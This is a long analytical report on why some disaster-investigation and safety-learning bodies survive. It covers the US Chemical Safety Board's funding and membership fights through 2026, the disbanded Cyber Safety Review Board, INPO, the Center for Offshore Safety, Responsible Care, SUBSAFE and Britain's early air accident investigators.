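Congress authorised the Chemical Safety Board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990. It had already responded to the Bhopal leak with a 1986 law that made plants tell local people which hazardous chemicals they kept. An explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people in October 1989, and another at an ARCO plant in Channelview, Texas, killed 17 in July 1990, while Congress was still working on the bill. These explosions probably did more than Bhopal to persuade lawmakers that the country needed an investigator, although the board was a small part of a very long law on air pollution.

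The Act created five seats, but it could not guarantee that a president would fill them or that a later Congress would fund them. In 1995 the Clinton administration, looking for savings, chose not to request money for the board. It wanted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, to investigate chemical accidents instead. Congress eventually provided about $4 million, and the board opened in January 1998.

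The Act also required the board to make companies report serious chemical releases, but the board issued no such rule until 2020, after a federal judge had ordered it to. Until then, it had to learn of many accidents from the news or other agencies.

### What $14 million buys

The board investigates releases from fixed sites that kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial property damage. Its investigators can enter a plant, demand documents and summon witnesses, but they cannot fine anyone. The EPA and the Labor Department must respond to its recommendations within 180 days, but companies and trade associations don't have to respond.

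The Chemical Safety Board had 42 staff in September 2025, about a tenth as many as the NTSB, and an annual budget of $14.4 million, according to its *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). It had issued 1,025 recommendations since 1998 and closed 902 of them, or 88 percent. The board's 88 percent is not comparable with the NTSB's 82 percent, because it must include any recommendations that the board closed after the recipient refused or never replied.

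Most serious accidents never get an investigation. Companies reported 120 incidents to the board in the 2025 fiscal year, and it sent staff to six new ones. Johnnie Banks, a former investigator, says in Kaur and Moss's *US Chemical Safety Board faces steep cuts during probe* that a major accident can require about 20 investigators, nearly half of the present staff. After Congress's auditors at the GAO criticised the board in 2008, it began to assess smaller accidents with significant consequences, according to AllGov's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)*. In 2025 it also started to publish summaries of incidents it could not visit, covering 81 that year. Other plants can learn what happened from these summaries, but they are closer to database entries than to investigations.

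The board has also been slow. By 2022 some of its open cases dated back to 2016. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* (2025) notes that the backlog grew during Trump's first term, when the board gained only one new member, Katherine Lemos. She was its only member for more than a year and resigned in 2022. Under the next chairperson, Steve Owens, the board cleared the backlog by December 2023. The four reports it finished in the 2025 fiscal year took between 365 and 465 days, not far from the twelve months that international rules recommend for air crashes. Vacancies probably contributed to the delays, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the board has worked much faster since 2022 without ever having all five members.

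Some of the Chemical Safety Board's worst trouble came from its own members. In 2014 a House committee published a report on mismanagement and alleged retaliation against whistleblowers under then-chairman Rafael Moure-Eraso. Another member, Beth Rosenberg, left that year after less than 18 months. In January 2015 Moure-Eraso and an ally outvoted the third member to give the chairman more control. Moure-Eraso resigned two months later under pressure from the White House. Former members told Kaur and Moss that politics had made it hard to keep consistent leadership and had at times delayed investigations.

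The Chemical Safety Board's inspector general now lists its empty seats among its main management challenges. The board replies that it has carried out its core mission well with two or three members, and points to 22 final reports in three years. Even so, with two members it has little room for another departure.

### A request for nothing

President Trump repeatedly proposed ending the Chemical Safety Board's funding during his first term, and Congress maintained or increased it each time. He proposed ending it again in his budget for the 2026 fiscal year, published in May 2025, and this time the board's own budget request was also for zero dollars. Joselow's *White House proposes shutting down chemical safety agency* quotes the request's argument that the board "duplicates substantial capabilities" of the EPA and OSHA. The request also included the complaint that the board recommended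 policies it had no authority to create or enforce.

Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, told Joselow that the White House had evidently imposed this language on the board. Under the 1990 Act, the board is supposed to send its budget requests to Congress independently. Chemical Facility Security News (2025), a specialist blog, said the document failed that requirement and expressed suspicion that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had written it. Neither source had direct evidence of who wrote it. Still, the board's annual report seven months later called the board "one of the most efficient and productive agencies in the federal government", which is hard to reconcile with a sincere request to close. The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* again gives a figure of zero, but attributes the proposal to the president and leaves out the criticism.

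The administration expected the closure to begin before the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists. The White House wanted to pay for it with about $844,000 from a fund Congress had set up for unexpected investigation costs.

The complaint about duplication has some basis, since several agencies may send people to the same plant to interview the same witnesses, but each agency is looking for different things. After a fatal refinery fire in Ohio in 2022, for example, OSHA proposed more than $156,000 in penalties because the company had broken existing rules, while the board recommended new policies on chemical overflows for refineries, according to Bloomberg Government. If the EPA and OSHA took over the board's work, they would have to investigate accidents that their own rules had failed to prevent.

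Many of the companies that the board investigates wanted to keep it. The board gives them safety expertise for free and cannot fine them. The American Chemistry Council, the main trade group for chemical manufacturers, lobbied the White House and Congress to keep the board, although it thanked the president for watching taxpayers' money. The Chlorine Institute called for full funding of the board or a comparable alternative, and the United Steelworkers union also supported the board. Courtney Malveaux, a lawyer who advises employers, said that companies of all sizes relied on the board's recommendations and that OSHA could not replace its expertise.

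The Senate first proposed $14.4 million for the Chemical Safety Board and the House $8.2 million. They settled on $14 million in a package that passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The package also funded several much larger agencies, so the votes are a poor measure of how many lawmakers cared about the board. Trump signed it on 23 January 2026. King & Spalding thought the $400,000 cut was too small to change the board's main work, according to its *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026).

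### The tank at Longview

On 26 May 2026, a tank failed at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, and released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a caustic liquid used to break down wood to make paper. The liquid blew out the walls of buildings and killed 11 people. Investigators from the Chemical Safety Board arrived the next day.

The president's budget for the 2027 fiscal year had already proposed abolishing the board, whose funding was due to run out at the end of September. The White House did not change its position after the accident. *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the White House budget office repeated the argument about duplication and also called the board "an unconstitutional independent agency".

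House Republicans had again proposed cutting the Chemical Safety Board's budget to about $8.2 million. Catherine Sandoval, who left the board in July 2025, warned that this amount would not support the board's existing staff. On 3 June the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment from Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, whose district includes Longview, that added more than $5 million and brought the budget back to $14 million, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026). In July she asked the Senate to do the same, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Urges Senate to Fund the Independent Watchdog Chemical Safety Board* (2026).

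The accident almost certainly helped her win the money so quickly. It is less clear that the accident saved the board, since Congress had rejected the same House cut a few months earlier without a disaster on this scale to prompt it.

The board published its first detailed findings on 28 August. ABC7 Chicago's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) reports that a contractor inspected the outside of the tank in July 2025 and found the lower walls thinner than the safe minimum. The contractor rated the tank "not fit for continued service" unless the company corrected the problem, and recommended an internal inspection and repairs. In October and again in February, the contractor found large areas still too thin. The company kept using the tank without doing the internal inspection or the repairs.

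On the night of the failure, workers had shut down a vessel that normally drew liquor from the tank, but liquor kept flowing in. The tank was nearly full by about 6:20 a.m. and failed less than an hour later, just after employees began arriving for work. The board has not yet determined the cause. Nippon has declined to comment on individual findings but says it is cooperating. The contractor's warning went to the owner, and the mill's union wants to know how managers evaluated it and used it in their decisions. A regulator might fine the company without answering that question.

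The board is running on temporary funding. Congress passed a stopgap on 2 September that funds agencies at their 2026 levels until 11 December, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. The House committee's bill would keep the board at $14 million for the full 2027 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026), but lawmakers had not finished the full-year budget by early December.

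The empty seats may become a bigger danger to the board than its budget. Biden appointed both remaining members, Owens and Sylvia Johnson. Owens had taken charge by July 2022 and Johnson had joined by February 2023, so their five-year terms will end by July 2027 and February 2028. If Trump appoints nobody, the board could have money and investigators but no members to approve a report.

### The cyber board

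The Department of Homeland Security launched the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, nine months after President Biden ordered its creation. It had 15 members, some from federal agencies and others from outside government, including employees of Google, Microsoft and Verizon. The department's cybersecurity agency provided its staff and funding.

The board never reviewed SolarWinds, although Biden's order required it to start there. In its first report, published in July 2022, the board warned that vulnerable copies of the Log4j software could remain in use for a decade or longer. Its second report, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large companies with simple tricks such as taking over employees' phone numbers.

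The third report had much more serious consequences for one company, Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

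The board had no power to subpoena witnesses or documents, so it depended on companies to cooperate. Microsoft did, perhaps because refusing would have looked worse. The board never established how the hackers got the key, but Microsoft did not know either, so a subpoena might not have helped. Subpoena power would matter more with a smaller company that had fewer government customers. The Biden administration asked Congress to put the board into law and give it subpoena power, but Congress did not act.

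Another weakness of the Cyber Safety Review Board was that its members included company employees, who could vote on the findings unless they recused themselves. In an NTSB investigation, companies only help gather the facts. The cyber board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, one of Microsoft's main competitors, and recused herself from the Microsoft review.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary issued a memo ending the appointments of everyone on the department's advisory committees. The cyber board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into several US telephone companies, and never published a report on the operation. Because the memo covered all the committees, it is not evidence that the administration wanted to punish the board for its findings. A bill introduced in November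 2026 would create a successor by statute.

### The power to dismiss

The White House removed Alvin Brown from the NTSB in May 2025 and Todd Inman in March 2026. Federal law allows a president to remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Chemical Safety Board's statute, as quoted by Mondaq, has the same limit.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business competition and consumer fraud. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such restrictions. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who use it. The dissenters replied that Congress had relied on independent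 agencies since 1887, and predicted chaos over which other officials the ruling covered.

The decision does not directly settle whether a president can dismiss members of investigation boards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court based its ruling on the FTC's powers to write binding rules, judge cases and sue, and declined to define the limits of executive power. Investigation boards have a better argument for protection because they mainly give advice. But the NTSB also hears pilots' appeals against penalties, and the Chemical Safety Board has a binding rule on reporting accidents. The Court had previously recognised an exception for expert bodies without substantial executive power, but it has now overruled the decision that created that exception. Members of both boards should probably assume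 that a president can dismiss them.

The ruling also weakens one argument for abolishing the Chemical Safety Board. Four weeks earlier, the White House had objected that the board's independence violated the president's right to oversee the executive branch. If he can now dismiss its members at will, he can oversee the board without closing it.

The NTSB's immediate problem is its small number of members. Michael Graham, the vice chairman, announced in August that he would retire on 2 October, little more than three months after the Senate had confirmed him for another term. Unless someone else joined by then, his departure would leave three members, the minimum the board legally needs to act (Ryan 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*). A single dismissal or resignation could then stop it from adopting reports.

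The Chemical Safety Board is less vulnerable to this problem. Its rules normally require three members for a decision, but when fewer than three are in office, the remaining members are enough. This allowed Lemos to run the board alone. A strict quorum can make a president bargain with the Senate over appointments, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but a president who wants a board to do nothing can leave its seats empty.

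Trump has not treated the NTSB that way. He reappointed Graham, and John DeLeeuw, a former airline safety executive, joined the board in March. The removals have not visibly made the board more timid towards the government. Eight months after Brown's dismissal, it put the FAA's failures first when it explained the Potomac collision, and in September, after the Court's ruling, it rejected a third of the FAA's replies. Any effect might be harder to see if the evidence were less clear or the White House cared more about the answer.

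### Which protections worked

The clearest difference between the two boards is that Trump needed Congress to abolish the Chemical Safety Board, while an official's memo was enough to empty the cyber board. The law helped the Chemical Safety Board even though it was not especially strong. Its limits on removing members may no longer hold, and its rule on independent budget requests did not prevent the strange request of 2025, but the board still existed when Congress voted on its funding.

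Having its own line in the federal budget also helped the Chemical Safety Board, even though it meant a fight every year. Gluesenkamp Perez could offer an amendment to restore a specific sum. The cyber board's costs were part of a larger agency's budget, so its supporters had no similar vote to win. INPO's member utilities fund it, so they could cut its budget but no president can. That budget is about eight times the Chemical Safety Board's.

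The Chemical Safety Board has few supporters, but they include employers and unions, who seldom agree about workplace safety. They could defend its budget but could not make a president nominate members, and the board has not had all five members since 2011. Some security specialists admired the cyber board, but it did not last long enough to build comparable support among the companies it might investigate. The NTSB has far more public support than either board, but that did not protect Brown or Inman.

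The quality of a board's work seems to have mattered least to its survival. The cyber board lost its members nine months after its most forceful report. Congress kept funding the Chemical Safety Board through its worst internal quarrels. The White House proposed closing that board while old cases were piling up, and again after the board had cleared them. Good reports probably helped to win over the chemical companies, whose support was useful in Congress, but they did not persuade the president to keep the board.

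## Why do some crises leave lasting learning bodies?

A disaster can produce a new institution within months, but the institution then has to survive decades in which little goes wrong. Political scientists have mostly studied the creation and survival of institutions separately. Their theories about how a crisis changes policy are better known, but their work on why agencies survive is more relevant to the Chemical Safety Board and the cyber board.

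### Solutions waiting for a problem

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the standard account of how a crisis changes policy. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979 with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely independently of one another. Specialists work on favourite proposals for years, often before anyone in power wants them. A crisis or an election then opens a "policy window", in which an advocate can attach a proposal to the problem everyone is worried about. The window usually closes before anyone can develop a new proposal.

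Several bodies founded after disasters fit this account. After Ladbroke Grove, Lord Cullen could draw on Britain's existing air and sea investigators when designing one for rail. US utilities had no institute to copy in 1979, but they could recruit from the nuclear navy, which already inspected its own reactors strictly. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of USS Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine.

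Balleisen's *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014) lists factors that separate significant reform after a crisis from cosmetic reform. The first is how much a government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked, which is close to Kingdon's point. Others include the scale of the harm, whether there are clear villains and victims, and whether people think the same thing could happen to them. A repeated crisis also helps, because it adds to the pressure and gives reformers time to improve their ideas, as happened with the DC-10 door failures of 1972 and 1974.

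Kingdon's theory is less useful when several prepared solutions compete for the same window, as they did after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) helps to explain which one succeeds. It compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a focusing event leads to more learning where an organised community is ready to interpret it. Seismologists and engineers used each large American earthquake to press for better building standards and research. There was no comparable community for hurricanes at the time, and Congress mostly discussed relief payments.

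When TWA Flight 514 crashed in 1974, aviation already had an organised community of pilots, airlines and NASA researchers on human error who knew what a reporting system should do. However, an organised community does not always want an independent body. In offshore drilling, the best-organised group was the industry's own trade association. Such a community also does not guarantee that a body will survive, and the cyber board did not survive despite having admirers.

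### Commissions and boards

Disasters and financial crashes almost always lead to special inquiries by legislative committees or one-off commissions, according to *Regulatory Disaster Scene Investigation (2014-2015)*, Bass Connections' description of a Duke University project. The project's members interviewed officials at the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board to find out whether permanent investigators could do this work in other fields. The resulting book, *Policy Shock* (2017), by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, suggests that governments should prepare for crises by creating standing expert agencies to find the causes and recommend policies.

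Commissions appeal to governments because a president can appoint one within days, choose its members and give it a deadline. A permanent board normally needs a law and a budget, which may take years, and it may later criticise the government that created it. A board also needs regular work. The NTSB always has new accidents to investigate, while a board for banking collapses might wait a decade between major investigations. One solution is to have one board cover several industries, as the Dutch did, although its investigators then need to understand all of them.

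*Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises* (Bennear, 2014) compares the NTSB with the Chemical Safety Board and concludes that independence is "necessary, but not sufficient". It also stresses leadership and good relations with industry and regulators. The NTSB's party system builds those relations during each investigation. The Chemical Safety Board had the same kind of legal independence, but internal quarrels drove away experienced investigators.

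### How often agencies die

Federal agencies may close more often than many writers on American government have assumed. The main evidence that they almost never close came from Herbert Kaufman, who examined 421 agencies in 1976 and found that only 27 had ended. He looked at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so his list left out any that began and ended between those dates.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this error by listing the agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. Of those 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, which is the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

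The work of an "ended" agency sometimes continues. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, place and function together, even when another agency took over much of its staff. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Such a transfer could still be serious for a learning institution, because its new parent agency might be the regulator whose mistakes it used to investigate.

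Lewis then estimated what changed an agency's hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency still in existence will end in a given year:

| Circumstance | Estimated effect on the yearly risk of closure |
|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | About half the risk of one that the executive created |
| President from a different party than at its creation | About 67% higher |
| Same party controls Congress and the presidency | About twice as high |
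| One party had full control at its creation, and the other has it now | About 236% higher |
| Agency has its own line in the budget | Slightly lower, but mostly indistinguishable from chance |

These figures fit the recent history of the two US boards fairly well, since only the Chemical Safety Board had its own statute. But Lewis excluded purely advisory bodies from his data, so his estimates do not strictly apply to the cyber board. They also offer little general support for the idea that a separate budget line protects an agency, though one helped the Chemical Safety Board.

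Lewis's *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004) covers the same period and finds that agencies lasted significantly longer when Congress had insulated them from the president through fixed terms, seats for both parties, or budget requests that bypass the White House. Lewis argues that a president has less influence over these agencies' policies, so the policies stay closer to what Congress wants and Congress has less reason to close the agencies. Harry Truman made the political case for insulation as a senator in 1938, when he said "Transportation should be no political football" in arguing for an independent commission to regulate waterways.

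Part of the effect may be selection, because Congress probably works harder to insulate the agencies it cares about most. The insulation has also weakened since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals.

Eric Patashnik looked beyond legal protections in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), arguing that a reform lasts when people and companies reorganise their affairs around it and would lose something if it ended. After Congress deregulated air fares in 1978, airlines built new hubs and changed their fleets, and few wanted the old system back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, created no similar group of defenders, and later Congresses added new breaks. Lewis mentions a related argument by Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell that in two-party parliamentary systems, where a new majority can easily repeal a law, politicians who want a policy to last organise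 the people it benefits.

INPO fits Patashnik's theory best. If it closed, insurers would have to replace its grades, the NRC would have to replace its accreditation of training, and utilities would need another regular source of other plants' methods. Chemical companies value the Chemical Safety Board's reports, but they could still run their plants the day after the board closed. The cyber board didn't last long enough for anyone to come to depend on it.

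### The oil industry's version of INPO

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killed 11 workers and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. That August, the presidential commission on the spill invited INPO officials to explain their work. According to Claims Journal, Michael Morris of American Electric Power, which ran a nuclear plant in Michigan and dozens of other power stations, said he always knew what was going on at his two reactors but was less sure about two of his coal units in Ohio. He thought a body like INPO for the oil industry would have spread the lessons about well pressure long before the blowout.

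The commission recommended an industry-funded safety body like INPO, with no role in lobbying. In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, instead set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. Both proposals were ready when the disaster created an opportunity for reform, and the one that was adopted required less of the industry.

The oil companies had weaker reasons than the utilities to police one another. They shared some of the damage when the government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf for several months. But BP paid most of the costs, no law made its rivals contribute as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactors, and some companies could move their rigs to other countries.

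The offshore oil and gas industry was also much more fragmented than the nuclear industry. The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) counts about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors in the Gulf. Several companies may work on one rig with different training and supervision, and no single association represents them all on safety. A reviewer from one nuclear plant can quickly understand another plant, but a drilling specialist may have little useful advice for a company that maintains old platforms in shallow water.

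The Center could not make companies join. Federal rules require offshore operators to have their safety management audited against a standard API wrote, but not to join the Center. Its place inside API was also a problem, because a lobby's job is to defend its members. Wallace's account of INPO's role includes its refusal to act as an advocate. In 2016 the National Academies repeated the commission's call for a separate body and suggested making the Center independent of API and requiring every organisation working offshore to join.

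The Center's first annual report showed no deaths, no losses of well control and no oil spills of 10,000 gallons or more in members' Gulf operations in 2013, results that Green (2015) highlighted in *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer*, an article for API. Across the whole industry, US offshore operations had three deaths and nine losses of well control in the 2013 fiscal year, the most in any year from 2009 to 2021, according to government figures in the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023). Members may have been safer than other companies, in which case the Center was collecting lessons mainly from the companies that needed them least.

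The industry's later record does not show whether the Center has helped. Losses of well control fell to zero in 2017, but there were four in 2021, when the rate per hour worked was almost twice its previous peak. Deaths averaged one a year from 2014 to 2018, then rose to six in both 2019 and 2020. These numbers are small, and the amount and type of drilling also changed.

By 2024 the Center's members accounted for 78 percent of offshore activity, according to Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog. Several smaller operators had not joined, including Cox, which had by far the most violations that year. Only two drilling contractors were members, and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, was not one of them. According to the blog, the Center has improved companies' safety management and shared useful lessons. But by the blog's calculation, the Center's reports included only 3 of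 the 12 workers who died in occupational accidents offshore between 2020 and 2024. Four of the others died when a helicopter crashed on a platform that a non-member operated.

INPO's most valuable work at Peach Bottom was with a company that resented it. The Center has no equivalent way to reach a reluctant company, because that company can decline to join.

### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry had tried voluntary self-regulation two decades earlier. After Bhopal and other accidents, the share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

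Members had to follow ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to keep reducing its waste, for example, but let it decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so over the programme.

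King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies; 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. For each plant, they then calculated the emissions expected from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that level.

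Companies with dirtier plants than their competitors were more likely to belong. After 1990, members' relative emissions also improved more slowly than those of non-members, by 0.045 standard deviations a year (a standard deviation measures how widely results vary). For individual plants, the difference was 0.021 standard deviations. Both differences were small but statistically significant.

The finding weakened when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They therefore called the claim that members improved more slowly "weakly supported". They were more confident that membership had not made companies improve faster.

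Their figures for total emissions show a similar pattern. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than 2 points. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while falling behind its competitors.

There are other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, or may already have made the easiest cuts. The study also measured routine pollution, not accidents, so it cannot show whether the programme made another Bhopal less likely. Still, it compared members with non-members, which no study of INPO in the United States can do.

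King and Lenox suggest why a shared reputation was not enough to change how chemical companies behaved. Fishermen who share a fishery lose income if they destroy the fish, whatever the public thinks. Chemical companies shared a public image, which their association could protect by changing people's opinions instead of the plants. A weak company could also join to look like a good one. INPO's members shared a reputation too, but their insurers and regulator could find out how well a plant was performing.

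The association later changed the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King said that it had appointed new leaders, introduced outside verification and created a system for disciplining companies that did not comply. His later research suggested that these changes helped. This supports the argument for sanctions, although King was describing the industry's response to his own work.

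### SUBSAFE

The US Navy adopted much stricter controls after the submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963, during a deep test dive off New England with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The reactor then shut down, and the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Some specialists still dispute this sequence.

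In December 1963 the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme for the parts of a submarine that keep water out and help it surface if water gets in. Shipyards must keep records that trace critical materials and prove that each weld or test met the standard, because an engineer's assurance is not enough. A manager who wants a submarine ready on time cannot waive a technical requirement unless separate technical and safety officials agree. Auditors check both the shipyards and the Navy's own offices, and people born long after the submarine Thresher sank learn about its loss in regular training.

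Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House committee in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it had lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, since many of the early submarines were primitive and some of the losses came in wartime. But SUBSAFE has kept its purpose for six decades, while NASA lost two space shuttles to failures with similar organisational causes. The board that investigated the loss of the second shuttle, Columbia, recommended that NASA learn from SUBSAFE.

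The Navy had advantages that no industry has. It owned every submarine, bore every loss and could bar uncertified submarines from operating at full depth. SUBSAFE also combines learning with enforcement. This matters less than it would in aviation, because its auditors mainly check welds and records and do not depend on people reporting their own mistakes.

### Conditions for durability

These cases suggest five conditions for a lasting learning body. It is more likely to survive if no single official can cancel its legal basis, opponents cannot easily cut its funding, and it has supporters who would lose something if it closed. It is more likely to keep learning if it can make reluctant organisations take part and is separate from the people it judges. The scores below are judgements based on the histories of five bodies.

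| Body | Hard to abolish | Secure money | Supporters who rely on it | Can reach reluctant firms | Separate from those it judges | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes, except by its members | Yes | Yes | Yes, through insurers and the NRC | Partly | Strong |
| NTSB | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Active, but short of members |
| Chemical Safety Board | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Active, with two of five members |
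| Cyber Safety Review Board | No | No | No | No | Partly | Dormant |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Active, but incomplete |

The Center for Offshore Safety has survived even though it is weak on the last two conditions, and Responsible Care lasted for years with the same weaknesses. Few people oppose a body that cannot trouble anyone, so survival alone is poor evidence that an institution is still learning. The Chemical Safety Board, by contrast, can investigate companies against their wishes, but it has to fight for its budget every year.

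A statute has not always protected a learning body from abolition. President Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board in 1940, using powers Congress had given him to reorganise the government. Those powers lapsed in 1984, so a statute gives such a body better protection now than it did then.

The table cannot test the five conditions, because they come from the cases it scores. Someone else could also reasonably score INPO lower on separation, since utility executives fill most of its board. Five bodies are too few to show which condition matters most. All five are also well known, because each lasted long enough or failed publicly enough for people to write about it. Kaufman's list of agencies had a similar fault, which made closure look much rarer than it was.

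The research on crises has the same limitation. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of *Policy Shock*, say they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed a crisis, because they wanted to study how it happened. They suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have produced significant regulatory change. A better test would start with every large disaster in a field, including those that led to nothing, and follow each proposed institution until it closed or the study ended. Lewis's study of federal agencies was not such a test, because it covered only agencies that the government created, and it did not start from disasters.

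## Has any learning body been created before a disaster?

One learning institution founded without a prior disaster would prove that a disaster isn't necessary. Britain's air accident branch probably comes closest, although many people had already died in small crashes. Four other candidates were founded after less harm, but they meet fewer of the four tests: permanence, access to evidence, separation from punishment, and findings that receive a response.

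### Britain's air accident investigators

By the end of 1911, nine of Britain's 110 qualified pilots had died in crashes. The Royal Aero Club, a private body that certified pilots, responded by setting up a committee to investigate both civilian and military accidents. The committee produced 26 reports before war broke out in August 1914, according to Jeff Jefford's history of the subject (Royal Air Force Historical Society, 2006). The first, in 1912, covered a crash that killed two people and suggested that the pilot might have regained control if he had been strapped in. But nobody had to act on the committee's findings, and in 1914 it recommended seat belts again after a sergeant fell out of his aircraft at about 400 feet.

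The army had a more direct interest because it owned aircraft and employed pilots. When the war began, the army and navy together had fewer than 250 pilots available. From March 1914, an army inspection department had to examine the wreckage of every fatal crash and write a report.

According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *AAIB Centenary Conference 14 October 2015*, Captain George Cockburn became the first Inspector of Accidents in 1915, and his appointment led directly to the present branch. Jefford describes a more gradual start, in which Cockburn was already the inspection department's chief aeroplane inspector in 1914 and a separate accidents department opened only in December 1917. That year Britain had 380 fatal accidents involving aircraft based there.

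The new department investigated 231 of the 2,681 serious accidents in 1918, choosing those it might learn from. By comparing crashes of the same type of aircraft, it found faults that a single wreck might not have revealed. When the wings of several DH 4 bombers collapsed, for example, investigators eventually worked out that the tailplane had failed first. The front edges of the SE5a fighter's wings failed nine times in the first half of 1918. The air force modified the aircraft, and there was only one such failure in the second half. The war ended that November, which may explain some of the difference, but few learning institutions have such direct evidence that they prevented accidents.

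In 1919 the Air Ministry kept the investigators on because it expected airlines to grow quickly and wanted to protect their passengers. British airlines had not yet had a disaster, so this decision is the best evidence that a government can act before one.

The investigators got strong legal powers three years later. The Air Ministry's *Air Navigation (Investigation of Accidents) Regulations, 1922* let an inspector examine the wreck, demand documents and summon the aircraft's owner, hirer and their employees. Anyone who refused without a good excuse could go to prison for three months. The inspector could not summon the manufacturer, although a formal court of investigation could.

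The early branch was much weaker on separation from punishment. Its inspectors could recommend that a pilot lose his licence, and they worked for the ministry that oversaw both the air force and civil aviation. Ministers decided whether to publish the inspectors' reports. The ministry usually kept accident information private, partly because it thought witnesses would be franker if it did and partly because it feared legal and insurance disputes. Today the branch is an independent unit within the Department for Transport, according to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *About us*, and its chief inspector reports directly to the Secretary of State.

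### Biologists raise the alarm

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to object to an experiment. Berg's team planned to combine genes from bacteria with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and one possible next step was to put the result into *E. coli*. Pollack pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed that step.

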